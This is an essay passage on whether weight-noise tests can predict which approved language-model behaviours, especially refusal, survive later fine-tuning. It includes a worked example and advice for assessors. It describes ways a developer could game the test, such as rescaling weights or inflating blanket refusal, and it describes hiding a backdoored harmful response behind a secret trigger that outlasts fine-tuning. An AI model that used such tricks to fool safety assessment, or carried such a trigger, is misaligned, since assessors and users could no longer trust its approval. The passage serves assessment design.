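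Some of the updates should push against an approved behaviour. Glass and colleagues deliberately used training data with a few examples that opposed one of their edits, because training that puts no pressure on a behaviour is a weak test of its resilience. The number of seeds needed depends on the kind of training. When Glass and colleagues ran one condition five times, the refusal rate had a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points, but Lee and colleagues saw far larger differences between seeds.

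Researchers who want to know why a behaviour fades need a copy of the model without the behaviour, so they can correct for drift. An assessor doesn't need this copy, because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests fails the requirement whatever the cause.

A high rank correlation can hide a serious error. Suppose the noise test ranks 40 behaviours perfectly, except that the one it rates most robust is the first to fail. The correlation is still 0.85. If that behaviour is refusal, the test would falsely reassure a safety assessor, so the number of losses it misses matters more than the correlation.

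### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor has approved 40 behaviours. The noise test flags 12 of them as fragile and clears the other 28, and an update then destroys 10 of the 40.

| | Lost | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the noise test | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Cleared by the noise test | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The noise test is informative, because choosing 12 behaviours at random would find 3 of the losses on average, and 7 or more only about once in 300 attempts. But 3 of the 28 behaviours it cleared (11%) were lost.

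That 11% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 28% if the behaviours are treated as independent. The real uncertainty is probably greater because the same update acted on all of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%, the assessor would need 299 cleared behaviours with no losses. At 28 per update, that would take 11 updates.

The rate also depends on how destructive the update is. Suppose the noise test always flags 70% of the behaviours that an update destroys and clears five sixths of those that survive.

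| Behaviours destroyed, out of 40 | Share of cleared behaviours that are gone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 26% |

An assessor who validated the test on gentle updates would be far too confident about a harsh one.

Whether 11% is tolerable depends on whether the developer retests all the cleared behaviours before release. If it does, the errors only delay the discovery of three losses. If it skips those retests, the saving is worthwhile on average only when a missed loss costs less than about nine times as much as a retest (1 ÷ 0.107). This could be true of a preference for short answers or a particular layout, since users would notice the change and the developer could correct it. It is very unlikely to be true of refusing to help with weapons, so an assessor should retest such behaviours after every update, whatever their noise tolerance.

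The average may also mislead because the errors are unlikely to be random. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, for example, ordinary fine-tuning damaged refusal much more than general knowledge, although the two had basins of about equal width. If a noise test tends to miss losses of refusal in particular, an overall rate of 11% understates the danger.

### Training to pass the test

Once approval depends on a noise score, developers have a reason to raise it. They could add noise to the weights during training, which in some experiments, such as Bansal and colleagues' work on a watermark, also helped behaviours survive. But weak dropout made Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 model more tolerant of noise while making it forget more after most updates. A developer could end up with a model like that without meaning to cheat, by trying ten training recipes and keeping the one with the best noise score.

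A cruder trick raises the score without changing the model's behaviour. Many language models rescale their internal signals to a standard size before each layer uses them. If a developer multiplies by 10 every weight matrix that writes to those signals, the rescaling cancels the factor and the answers stay practically the same. Noise of a fixed size in those matrices then does about as much damage as noise a tenth as large did before. Fine-tuning at the old learning rate would also change the enlarged model less, but the model would learn less too. Raising the rate to compensate should bring the forgetting back. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights defeats this trick, but not the others.

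A developer could also make the model refuse more requests of every kind. A model that refuses nearly everything will probably keep refusing harmful requests under heavy noise, but it will be much less useful. The assessor should therefore include harmless requests in the tests and limit how many the model may refuse.

The best protection is to measure some retention directly. After the developer hands over the weights, the assessor could choose a few updates at random from a large private collection, apply them and retest the behaviours. A developer can train a model to pass a known noise test, but the surest way to do well on many unknown updates is to make the behaviours last. Short trial runs may be enough, since Feng and colleagues could rank training recipes early in the final fine-tuning.

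California law also offers some protection. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption could cover a developer that sincerely trusted a poor test.

### Durable behaviours that nobody wants

High noise tolerance is desirable only when the assessor wants to keep the behaviour. Suppressed refusal, which a safety assessor would consider a fault, survived Glass and colleagues' reinforcement learning almost intact. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, misbehaviour learned early in pretraining was also harder to remove. A training method that makes every behaviour more durable will also make a model's faults harder to correct.

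An assessor should therefore list known faults separately and read their noise results in the opposite way. A fault that withstands a lot of noise may need more corrective training than usual. Once the developer has corrected it, the correction becomes a behaviour to protect, and if the correction tolerates little noise, the fault may return with the next update.

Unknown faults are harder to deal with, because a noise test can score only the behaviours that someone thought to test. Someone could use watermarking methods to tie a harmful response to a secret trigger and make it outlast later fine-tuning. An assessor who did not know the trigger could not score that response before or after the update.
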